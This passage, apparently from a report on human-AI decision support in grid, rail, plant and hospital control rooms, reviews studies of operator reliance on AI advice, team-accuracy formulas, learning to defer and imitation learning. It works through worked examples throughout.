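TenneT did not run this whole process every evening in the first deployment, partly because of computing time. The developers considered an hour's wait acceptable for evening planning, but the initial screening and the full check could take too long. The other reason was that operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it to a real grid. If each takes five minutes, 25 new plans would take more than two hours.

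The developers therefore ran the search offline on many past days and gave the operators a fixed shortlist of plans. For each new day, the tool only runs the full load-flow check on the listed plans and fills in the table. The developers update the list less often, for example monthly, after reviewing new plans with the operators. Operators can get to know the plans and concentrate on how well each one suits tomorrow's forecast. However, an unusual day may need a plan that is not on the list.

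Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include the tool's lead developer, identify several other gaps. Operators cannot enter their own remedial actions and compare them with the tool's. The tool helps them choose between plans but does not directly support their learning, trust or motivation. The researchers suggest alerts when a plan contains an action new to the operator, and questions about whether a plan fits what the operator knows. They also want the tool to estimate uncertainty. A plan that peaks at 98% looks safe in the table, but a small forecast error could push it over the limit.

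### What an option list can miss

If the table contains no plan free of overloads, the operator may conclude that none exists and pay for redispatch instead. That conclusion is safe only if the search was complete. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) used TenneT's data for one very congested day to test how much an incomplete search can miss. With all couplers closed, the worst N-1 loading that day was 144% of the limit.

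At least 19,590 layouts were available at every hour, so there were more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways to fill the day. Their exact method makes the problem manageable by dividing the day into blocks of consecutive hours with the same layout. Operators want few changes, and there are only 33,649 ways to place five changes in 24 hours. For a division of the day *M* and a maximum number of open couplers *d*, the lowest achievable loading is

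$$L(M,d)=\max_{B\in M}\;\min_{g:\,d(g)\le d}\;\max_{t\in B}\;L(g,t)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each layout *g* with at most *d* open couplers, it takes the loading in the worst hour of block *B*. It then selects the layout for which this loading is lowest. The plan's overall loading is that of its worst block. The best layout for one block doesn't depend on the layouts chosen for the others, so the program doesn't have to try every combination.

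The program does this for every division up to a set number of changes, and also tries the default layout in different blocks. It then keeps the plans on the *Pareto front*, those that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The four objectives are worst loading, open couplers, layout changes, and hours away from the default layout.

Once the load flows were ready, the exact method took less than three minutes and found 83 distinct trade-offs. The researchers also ran an evolutionary search, which improves a population of plans by combining and altering them, for up to 30 minutes. Its best version found 9 of the 83, and every plan it produced left an overload. The exact method found plans with no overload, including some that changed the layout only once during the day.

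GridOptions does not use this evolutionary search, and Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions. But GridOptions also relies on sampling, and its random weights can miss good plans in another way. Consider three plans with invented figures:

| Plan | Layout changes | Worst loading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 112% |
| B | 1 | 99% |
| C | 2 | 84% |

If each change counts as much as *w* percentage points of loading, plans A, B and C score 112, 99 + *w* and 84 + 2*w*, where lower is better. B beats A only if *w* is below 13 and beats C only if *w* is above 15, so no choice of weights ranks B first, even though it removes the overload with the least switching. GridOptions keeps several plans for each set of weights, so it is less likely to leave out a plan like B, but it still could.

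Even a complete search leaves the problem of what to display, because 83 trade-offs are too many to study in an evening and each represents, on average, about two million plans with identical scores. The exact method also assumes that the forecast is correct, uses the DC approximation, and cannot include GridOptions' objective of reducing switching between successive layouts. An option list would be easier to trust if it showed what the search had covered. A table full of red cells may only mean that the search failed, whereas "No plan with up to five changes avoids an overload under this forecast" gives the operator a reason to turn to redispatch.

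### Editing the AI's plan

Even a complete search considers only the constraints its designers could put into the model. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on switching actions, of which optimisation software can directly include four. The others include short-circuit currents, wear on equipment, staff availability and the order in which switches must operate. Operators know a lot about these, so the researchers built a prototype in which an operator can confirm, change, add or forbid an action and then run the optimisation again. For each hour, the operator can fix the layout, allow a selection of layouts, or reopen the choice completely.

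In a demonstration on a 120-node test grid modelled on the German network expected in 2037, the optimiser's plan needed 76 switching actions over twelve hours, largely because it kept alternating between two layouts. The researchers suspected that these layouts were nearly equivalent, so they fixed each in turn and recalculated. Both resulting plans were at most 0.5% worse on the optimiser's objective, which covers redispatch costs and a penalty for curtailing renewables. After further edits, including a manual change to one substation, the plan needed 10 actions and was 0.2% worse than the original. The optimiser could not have found this plan by itself, because the edited layout was not among its candidates.

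This is a single example, worked through by the tool's developers, who do not report how long the editing took. Still, it shows why it matters that GridOptions has no way to enter a plan. The user guessed which differences were unimportant, and the software could test that guess at once.

### Showing the limits on action

An *ecological interface* shows operators the limits on what they can do, which helps them judge plans. Mussi and colleagues explain that its designers start with the work environment, whose physical laws and operating rules define a safe range of actions. That range is initially the same for a person and an AI.

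Suppose a freight train is 12 km from a junction. A passenger train will clear the junction in 8 minutes, and another will need it in 12. Ignoring safety margins, the freight train must average between 60 and 90 km/h to pass between them. A conventional display gives the positions and times and leaves the dispatcher to do the calculation. A system that recommends a single speed might show 75 km/h. An ecological display would shade the band from 60 to 90, so the dispatcher could see that both 75 and 65 would work. If the first passenger train lost two minutes, the top of the band would fall to 72, and the dispatcher would see that 75 was now too fast.

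Showing the operator a band of safe values could shorten checking considerably. It works best for quantities that vary smoothly, such as a train's speed or a generator's output. Substation layouts are harder to display because a small change in switching can redirect the flow across the network, so the safe layouts do not form a continuous band. A designer can still show how much margin each power line has. The display also reflects only the data it receives, so a crew on the track will not narrow the band unless someone has entered their presence into the system.

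Ecological design deals with what to display and in what form. Mussi and colleagues combine it with the Joint Control Framework, which helps designers decide when the operator needs each level of information.

### Details on request

Designers can also save the operator time with *progressive disclosure*, which means showing a summary first and letting the operator open the details. In GridOptions, the operator compares plans in the table, then opens a particular hour to see the loading after each possible failure. However, the operator may never open the detail that would have changed the decision.

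InteractiveAI, a prototype assistant, applies a similar idea to a whole control-room screen. The French research institute IRT SystemX developed it with RTE, the railway company SNCF, Dassault Aviation and the telecoms company Orange, according to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025), and AI4REALNET now builds on it. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, a presentation of the project's software, describes its four panels:

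- a live view of the network, with tools such as zooming
- a timeline with the history of events
- notifications about risks and events
- AI suggestions that the operator can adopt

The panels are an attempt at "hypervision", which brings information from many applications into one interface and organises it around tasks instead of alarms.

Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues (2026), in *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering*, describe how they designed the assistant through workshops with operators and other experts. The companies first had to agree on terms. RTE used "constraint" where SNCF used "incident" and Dassault used "failure", so the designers settled on "event". The participants then corrected scenarios, sketches and mock-ups. In the resulting design, the AI offers recommendations or background information only when the operator asks. The operator can then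 apply a recommendation or propose another solution.

Having the AI wait for a request before it shows suggestions lets operators form their own view first, which should reduce anchoring. Waiting also uses up time before the deadline, although the AI could calculate its suggestions in advance and hold them until the operator asks. The notifications have to appear unprompted, because operators won't ask for help with a problem they have not noticed. At the time of the paper's 2024 conference, the designers had not yet evaluated the final prototype with its users.

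### What experiments have measured

Two experiments compared evidence-based displays with ordinary recommendations. Both used members of the public, and they reached different results.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of twelve houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer. Where the AI's answer was hidden, they measured reliance by checking whether people's choices matched it. They also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth (lower is better).

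| | Answer and evidence | Same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance** | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| **Under-reliance** | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| **Brier score** | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| **Total time** | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Evidence on all prices greatly reduced over-reliance, raised under-reliance by a smaller amount, and did not significantly change the time taken. But in a follow-up where participants explained their choices, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw evidence on all prices chose it.

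The researchers had selected the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which makes over-reliance especially costly. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the rate of errors from misplaced reliance is

$$E=(1-p)\times\text{over-reliance}+p\times\text{under-reliance}$$

At the measured rates, *p* must be below about 76% for evidence on all prices to produce fewer such errors than a recommendation. This threshold is rough because people would probably behave differently with a more accurate AI. Over-reliance may also do more harm than under-reliance in a control room, which would make the evidence worth having at higher accuracies too.

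Kornowicz (2024) tested progressive disclosure more directly in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Some participants had no AI, and others saw a recommendation, evidence, or both. The last group had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against.

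Letting participants request evidence did not improve their estimates. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.23, compared with 0.17 for those who saw only a recommendation and 0.20 for those without AI, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Participants who could request evidence took about 52 seconds per estimate, while those with only a recommendation or no AI took about 41. All groups reported similar workloads. Of the participants who could request evidence, 63% opened all of it every time.

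Kornowicz also asked people how they had decided. Those without AI mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, while those with any form of AI support mentioned 1.6 to 2.0. Evidence shown by an AI may therefore replace some of a person's own analysis, even when the AI makes no recommendation.

Differences between the AI models may partly explain why the two experiments conflict. Kornowicz's model was right in 15 of 20 cases (75%), close to the 76% accuracy at which the displays in the house-price experiment would neither help nor hurt. His task also had only two possible outcomes, which left participants less to compare.

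Grid operators know their network, have to justify their decisions, and often work against a deadline, so they may use evidence differently from people guessing a stranger's income. AI4REALNET has prepared tests of workload, trust and user experience with InteractiveAI, but its CORDIS summary of work up to September 2025 includes no results from operators.

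## When operator and AI together do better than either alone

An operator and an AI achieve complementarity when they perform better together than either does alone. A team can do better than the unaided operator but worse than the AI alone, in which case the operator's involvement has made the decisions less accurate. Whether a team achieves complementarity depends on how good each party is, how often they make the same mistakes, and what the operator does when they disagree.

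### Team accuracy

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a line will overload within the hour. The operator forms a view, sees the AI's answer, and either keeps that view or switches. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the operator in 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. On average, 100 cases would divide like this:

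| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Operator wrong** | 18 | 2 |

When the two agree, the operator has no reason to switch, so 72 decisions will be right and 2 wrong. The other 26 depend on two switching rates. Let *r*<sub>+</sub> be how often a wrong operator adopts a right answer from the AI, and *r*<sub>−</sub> how often a right operator adopts a wrong one. The operator starts with 80 right decisions, gains a share *r*<sub>+</sub> of the 18, and loses a share *r*<sub>−</sub> of the 8. Team accuracy is therefore

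$$T=0.80+0.18\,r_+-0.08\,r_-$$

More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the operator's, and *b* the share of cases in which both are wrong. Then

$$T=h+r_+(1-h-b)-r_-(1-a-b)$$

The first bracket is the share of cases in which only the operator is wrong, and the second is the share in which only the AI is wrong. If their errors are independent, *b* is (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

If both switching rates are 0.5, the team scores 85%, five points better than the operator alone but five points worse than the AI alone. With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, it scores 92% and beats both. If the operator made every correct switch and no wrong ones, the team would score 98%, because switching can't fix the 2% of cases that both get wrong.

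The team with equal rates could not have beaten the AI at any level of trust. If *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub> both equal *r*, the formula reduces to *T* = *h* + *r*(*a* − *h*), a weighted average of the two accuracies. As *r* rises from 0 to 1, the team's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. For the team to exceed 90%, the operator has to switch more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong. If *r*<sub>−</sub> is 0.3, for example, the operator keeps the correct answer in 5.6 of the 8 cases in which only the AI is wrong. The team then beats the AI if the operator rejects the AI's answer in fewer than 5.6 of the 18 cases in which only the AI is right, so *r*<sub>+</sub> must be above about 0.69.

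Measuring these rates requires a record of the operator's initial judgment, which a control room can't get if it displays the AI's advice immediately. *r*<sub>−</sub> measures over-reliance and 1 − *r*<sub>+</sub> measures under-reliance, but only when the operator and the AI initially disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when they agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls *r*<sub>+</sub> "relative positive AI reliance" and 1 − *r*<sub>−</sub> "relative positive self-reliance".

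A better display does not necessarily widen the gap between how often people follow an AI's right advice and how often they follow its wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI used several types of data and was right in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, explanations, or both. The share of trials in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest. It rose because people followed the AI more often, but they did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Across all the displays, they followed about 72% of its right advice and 61% of its wrong advice. If they had always followed the AI, they would have scored 75%.

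### When both make the same mistakes

In a control room, the operator's and the AI's errors are probably not independent, because both often rely on the same forecast and sensors. If the wind forecast is wrong, both may wrongly expect a power line to stay within its limit.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express this overlap as a correlation ρ between the two parties' errors. The share of cases that both get wrong is

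$$b=(1-a)(1-h)+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,h(1-h)}$$

For accuracies of 90% and 80%, this is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. In the table, the switching rates stay at 0.8 and 0.3, and only the correlation changes.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the AI wrong | Best possible team | Team with rates 0.8 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2% | 92% | 89% |
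| 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 88% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the team that did well before does worse than the AI alone, even though the operator and the AI are each as accurate as before and the operator is just as discerning. In the bottom row, the operator is wrong every time the AI is wrong, so the operator cannot correct any of the AI's errors. A designer who knows only the two accuracies cannot tell which row applies.

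Guo and colleagues also proved that, above a certain correlation, no rule that uses only the two parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party. As errors coincide more, the remaining disagreements are increasingly cases in which both parties are close to guessing, so confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Their simple formula for the threshold holds only for parties barely better than chance. For accuracies of 90% and 80% it gives an impossible correlation of 3.1, so a control room could not use it to find its own threshold. The proof also doesn't cover dialogue that produces a new answer, such as the switching plan that Gardner and colleagues reached by editing an optimiser's output. This matters in control rooms because the best remedy may be one that neither party first proposed.

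Developers could try to build an AI whose errors differ from people's, but this seems hard. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), current models do not by default have the right pattern of errors on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and prompts meant to make their errors differ from people's had little effect. It may be easier to give the operator information that the AI lacks. For example, the operator could telephone the crew at a substation, which would probably help the team more than looking at the same screen again.

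### Learning to defer

In the examples so far, the operator decides whose answer to use, but in *learning to defer* the AI decides. Developers train it to answer and to recognise cases that a particular person would handle better, which it hands over to that person.

For each case *x*, the AI has an answer *f*(*x*) and a deferral decision *d*(*x*), which is 1 if it hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. The operator's answer is *m* and the right answer is *y*. Training tries to minimise the expected number of errors by whoever ends up deciding:

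$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-d(x))\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]+d(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big]$$

The best possible rule is for the AI to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right on that case (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*). In practice, a common training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Each training example raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the person got that example right. In use, the AI hands over a case when "defer" has the highest score.

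Suppose that 80% of overload warnings are routine, and that the AI judges 95% of these correctly and the operator 79%. The other 20% come during maintenance, when the AI is right 70% of the time and the operator 84%. Overall, the AI is still right 90% of the time and the operator 80%. If the AI handles the routine cases and hands the maintenance cases to the operator, the team is right 92.8% of the time. Neither needs to be good at judging the other's advice, because only one of them answers each case.

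The drawback is that nobody checks the cases the AI decides on its own, so the design is no longer advisory. In a control room where the operator must make every decision, the same rule could instead determine when the AI offers a recommendation.

Most such systems assume the person's reliability stays the same. If the operator in the example is tired at the end of a night shift and judges only 60% of the maintenance cases correctly, the team's accuracy falls to 88%, which is worse than letting the AI decide everything. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Even in a simple image-labelling task, Mou and colleagues found nine people whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first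 and second halves of a session.

One method gives the AI a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right, so that it defers less to someone who is doing badly. The method outperformed standard learning-to-defer methods in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, although for the photographs their accuracy followed the curves of real annotators.

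The AI gets evidence of the operator's performance only from the cases it hands over, and between them it relies on the last result. If it stops deferring to a tired operator, it gets no evidence that the operator has recovered. The operator may also be unavailable, for example while on a telephone call. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes experiments in which both the skill and the availability of experts change over time. Deferring to the operator can itself cause fatigue, and Mou and colleagues mention a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that models a person's accuracy as a function of accumulated workload.

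### A simulated chemical plant

These calculations assume one clear answer per case, but a process operator has to notice a fault, find its cause and make a series of adjustments while alarms sound. The EU-funded project Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems tested AI support for this work on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people and analysed the results of 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups, each with one more form of support than the last:

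- Group 1 (22 people) had paper procedures and an alarm list with no priorities.
- Group 2 (23 people) had prioritised alarms.
- Group 3 (21 people) also had the procedures on screen.
- Group 4 (21 people) also had an AI adviser.

The adviser combined a probabilistic model of the plant, built from expert knowledge, with reinforcement learning. It detected a fault early, warned of the likely consequences, and gave a shortened set of steps that fitted the current situation. The participant still carried out the steps.

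Each participant worked through three scenarios. In Scenario 1, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In Scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup while regulating a pump. In Scenario 3, the hardest, a temperature controller failed, alarms flooded the screen, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague in the plant could repair the cooling.

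Comparing Groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the AI, because they otherwise had the same tools.

| Group 4 compared with Group 3 | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reaction** | Faster | Faster | No significant difference |
| **Recovery** | Faster | Faster | Not applicable |
| **Accuracy of adjustments** | No significant difference | Better | No significant difference |
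| **Number of alarms** | Fewer | Fewer | No significant difference |
| **Severity of consequences** | No significant difference | Less severe | No significant difference |
| **Error rate** | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The AI made people faster at the two easier tasks but did not significantly reduce the rate of failure in any scenario. With 21 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large reduction. In Scenario 3, the only significant difference was that Group 4 acknowledged more alarms, and one such result in 34 comparisons could easily be due to chance. Prioritising alarms is a much simpler measure, and Group 2, which had prioritised alarms, had a significantly lower error rate than Group 1 in that scenario. A plant with a poor alarm list might therefore gain more from fixing the list than from adding an AI.

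Part of the problem was that people did not use the advice. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. Others tried to follow the AI and the full procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. In the formula, these participants had a low *r*<sub>+</sub>, caused as much by a crowded screen as by poor judgement. They had also received only an hour of training.

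The AI's effect on situation awareness is unclear. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a preprint from the project, report that the AI reduced perceived workload and increased situation awareness in a comparison with 47 participants. The journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), repeats this in its abstract, but its introduction warns that situation awareness may fall and that people may over-rely on the system. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, likewise describe a trade-off between performance, which improves, and situation awareness, which may decline as people come to depend on the guidance. Faster recovery is good for the plant, but an operator who has followed instructions without understanding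 the fault is poorly prepared if the next instruction is wrong.

The experiment also cannot show that operator and AI together do better than either alone, because it did not test the AI running the plant by itself. Group 4 outperformed people without the AI on several measures, but an automatic controller using the same advice might have done better or worse than Group 4.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

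A hospital study separated good advice from bad, which the plant experiment did not, and its results show how much damage a high *r*<sub>−</sub> can do. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, summarise their experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who later had an emergency and low concern for the others.

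Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant vital signs, or with both. They performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading, consistently mistaking emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

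This team looked promising beforehand because the algorithm struggled with cases that unaided nurses found easy. In the terms used above, *b* was low and the possible gain was large. The team lost that gain because participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions and gave up judgements they would have got right alone. Morey and colleagues think this happened because the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, not because they were lazy or consciously let the AI decide. If so, telling staff to be more careful is unlikely to help much.

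An average could easily hide the cases where AI makes performance worse. Suppose a tool improves performance by 60% for nine patients out of ten and worsens it by 108% for the tenth. The average gain is about 43%, even though one patient in ten receives much worse care. Team accuracy has the same weakness because it counts every error equally. A grid operator who prepares for an overload that never comes wastes some effort, but one who dismisses a real overload may lose the line. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together on challenging cases, and reporting results separately for when the AI does well, struggles and fails.

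### What the syntheses add

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task, so researchers have also pooled them. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

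On average, the combination beat both people and the AI when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment, in both of which the AI was 73% accurate. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

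By the team-accuracy formula, if errors were independent, people could have reached 69% on the reviews by following the AI in 78% of disagreements, regardless of whether it was right. But they could not have reached 90% on birds by following it indiscriminately at any fixed rate. They must have adopted at least 65% of the AI's right answers when they were wrong, and no more than 22% of its wrong answers when they were right.

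*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) helps to explain the losses. Berger, Burton and colleagues went back to the same 74 papers and looked at whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may account for the difference. Still, it makes sense that people cannot learn to tell when an AI's explanations are misleading if they never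 find out when it was wrong.

The largest and newest synthesis is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*), who used AI agents to find, read and code studies of generative AI. The analysis updates itself as new work appears. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
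| **AI studied** | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| **Compared with people alone** | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| **Compared with the better party alone** | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

Better AI has not closed the gap, which supports the argument that accuracy alone does not make a good team. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the comparison with the better of the two, human or AI, is based on far fewer results than the comparison with people alone.

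In the new synthesis, teams that divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks, did better relative to the better of the human or AI alone than teams that did not. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to show an effect. The new result favours having an AI screen thousands of switching plans and an operator judge whether the crews can carry them out, rather than having both answer the same question and the operator pick between their answers. The result is a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test it.

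Neither synthesis transfers directly to control rooms. The 2026 one excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, and tools such as GridOptions are closer to conventional optimisation than to a chatbot. As Vaccaro and colleagues pointed out in 2024, comparison with the better party may also be the wrong test where law or safety rules out letting the AI decide alone. In such a control room, the practical question is whether operators do better with the AI than without it, and on average they do. But if the AI alone would do better still, leaving the decision to the operator reduces accuracy, and those running the control room should be able to explain what they gain in return, such as protection against rare failures that the tests did not include.

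### Would expert operators do better?

Much of this evidence comes from students and members of the public who had little experience of the task and even less of the AI, so it may understate what trained operators would achieve. The 2024 synthesis found gains where people were better than the AI, and operators know their networks well. Operators may also have information that the AI lacks, which would make the two less likely to make the same errors. In the 2026 synthesis, people recruited through online crowdwork platforms gained less from AI than other participants. Laboratory studies also rarely give people the feedback and practice that operators would get over months of working with the same system.

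However, the 2024 synthesis found no significant difference between types of participant. The crowdwork result is an improvement over people working alone, so it does not show that experts working with AI do better than both the experts alone and the AI alone. Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will benefit from AI or recover from its mistakes. They base this claim on studies in general, and their own sample of 12 licensed nurses is too small to settle it.

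The formula also gives a reason for caution. Suppose an expert operator is right 92% of the time and works with the same 90% AI, again with independent errors. Then

$$T=0.92+0.072\,r_+-0.092\,r_-$$

If both switching rates are 0.5, the team scores 91%, slightly below the expert's 92% alone. With rates of 0.8 for correct advice and 0.3 for wrong advice, it scores 95%. Experts start from a higher score, which leaves fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, and the gain still depends on telling good advice from bad. An expert who ignores the AI stays at 92%, which may partly explain why radiologists in earlier studies used advice less after forming their own view.

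Operators also learn less from working with an AI when the results of their decisions are hard to see. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder. A dispatcher who rejects the AI's plan sees how the chosen plan turned out but not how the AI's would have. A grid operator who acts to prevent an overload may never know whether it would have happened otherwise.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the laboratory averages to predict results in any particular control room, but it does not show that experts and AI complement each other. Trials with working staff, such as a randomised one with emergency call-takers, are a better guide. A control room could also test its own operators on recorded cases by noting their first answer, showing them the AI's, and scoring the operators and the AI alone and together. Measuring *r*<sub>−</sub> is the hard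 part because it takes many cases. If the operator is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, only about eight cases in a hundred give the operator a chance to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, so collecting 50 of them would take about 625 cases. Researchers can shorten the test by including more of the AI's mistakes, but operators may then notice that the AI is often wrong and trust it less than they would at work.

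## How the AI learns from operators

Developers can use records of operators' decisions to train the AI as well as to test the team. These records are useful for training because much of what operators care about is hard to write down as a formula. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) gives an example from conflict resolution, the work of keeping aircraft apart. Controllers expect standard flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural. Optimisation programs often produce flight paths that meet every formal constraint but look erratic to controllers, who trust these paths less and find them harder to put into standard radio phrases.

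### What each signal reveals

Developers can draw on several kinds of evidence about an operator's judgement, and all of them leave something out.

| Signal | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance or rejection** | Whether the plan seemed good enough at that moment | Which part was wrong, and what the operator wanted instead |
| **Edited plan** | What the operator changed, and in which direction | Whether the operator approved of the rest or never looked at it |
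| **Demonstration** | A complete solution in the operator's own style | How much worse the alternatives would have been |
| **Comparison of options** | How the operator trades one goal against another | Whether any of the options was good |
| **Operating log** | What operators did in thousands of real situations | Their reasons, and anything they learned by telephone |

An AI can learn the wrong lesson when logs leave out the reason for an operator's action. For example, a log might record that a dispatcher held a freight train for ten minutes, but not that the driver had reported a brake fault. A model trained on that log may learn to hold freight trains that have no fault.

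Edits are more informative than rejections if the interface allows the edit the operator wants. MAHALO, an EU-funded project on AI advice for air traffic controllers, recorded whether a controller accepted an advised turn, adjusted it by a few degrees, reversed its direction or changed the aircraft's altitude instead. In the first round of simulations, controllers could not reject the advice and move the other aircraft instead, so the data from that round cannot show how often they would have preferred to. The researchers added a reject button for the second round.

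### Copying decisions

*Imitation learning* trains a model to predict what an expert would do in a given situation. Developers collect pairs of situations and actions, and training raises the probability the model assigns to the expert's action. Developers don't have to specify a reward. But the model also copies the expert's mistakes, and if its own actions take the network into a state the expert never faced, it has no example to follow.

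Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, trained a grid agent that outperformed the expert it imitated, which was another program. Whenever a line exceeds 90% of its limit, the expert program simulates all 2,030 available switching actions and chooses the one that minimizes the highest line loading.

Ordinary imitation would record only the winning action, which researchers call a hard label. Hassouna and colleagues used soft labels, which give every action a share according to its simulated result. If action *a* in state *s* would leave the busiest line at a loading of ρ<sub>*a*</sub>, its share is

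$$\Psi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{(1-\rho_a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{(1-\rho_{a'})/\tau}}$$

The constant τ, set at 0.01, controls how sharply the shares favour the best action. For three actions that would leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95%, the shares are about 73%, 27% and almost zero. The model can therefore learn that the 86% action is a reasonable substitute and the 95% action is not.

The researchers tested the agents on 52 simulated weeks, on a scale where doing nothing scored 0 and getting through every week without a grid failure scored 80. The expert program scored 37.9, a model trained on hard labels scored 38.3, and the same type of model trained on soft labels scored 43.8. Both models simulated their suggestions before acting, so some of their success came from the simulator, but the gap between them came from the labels.

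This does not show that an AI can surpass human operators by imitating them, because the soft labels depended on a simulated score for every alternative, and an operator's decision shows only the action taken. Developers could get some of the missing information by asking operators to rank a few alternatives. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET developed an agent of this type for "preference-based decision-making", but the agent that Hassouna and colleagues tested had learned from a program's calculations, not from operators' preferences.

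### Inferring goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Developers can then use this reward to train an AI for changed conditions, such as a network with a new power line, where copying the expert's actions may no longer work. *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) explored a related idea, aiming to learn how to generate workable flight paths in dense traffic instead of designing the rules by hand.

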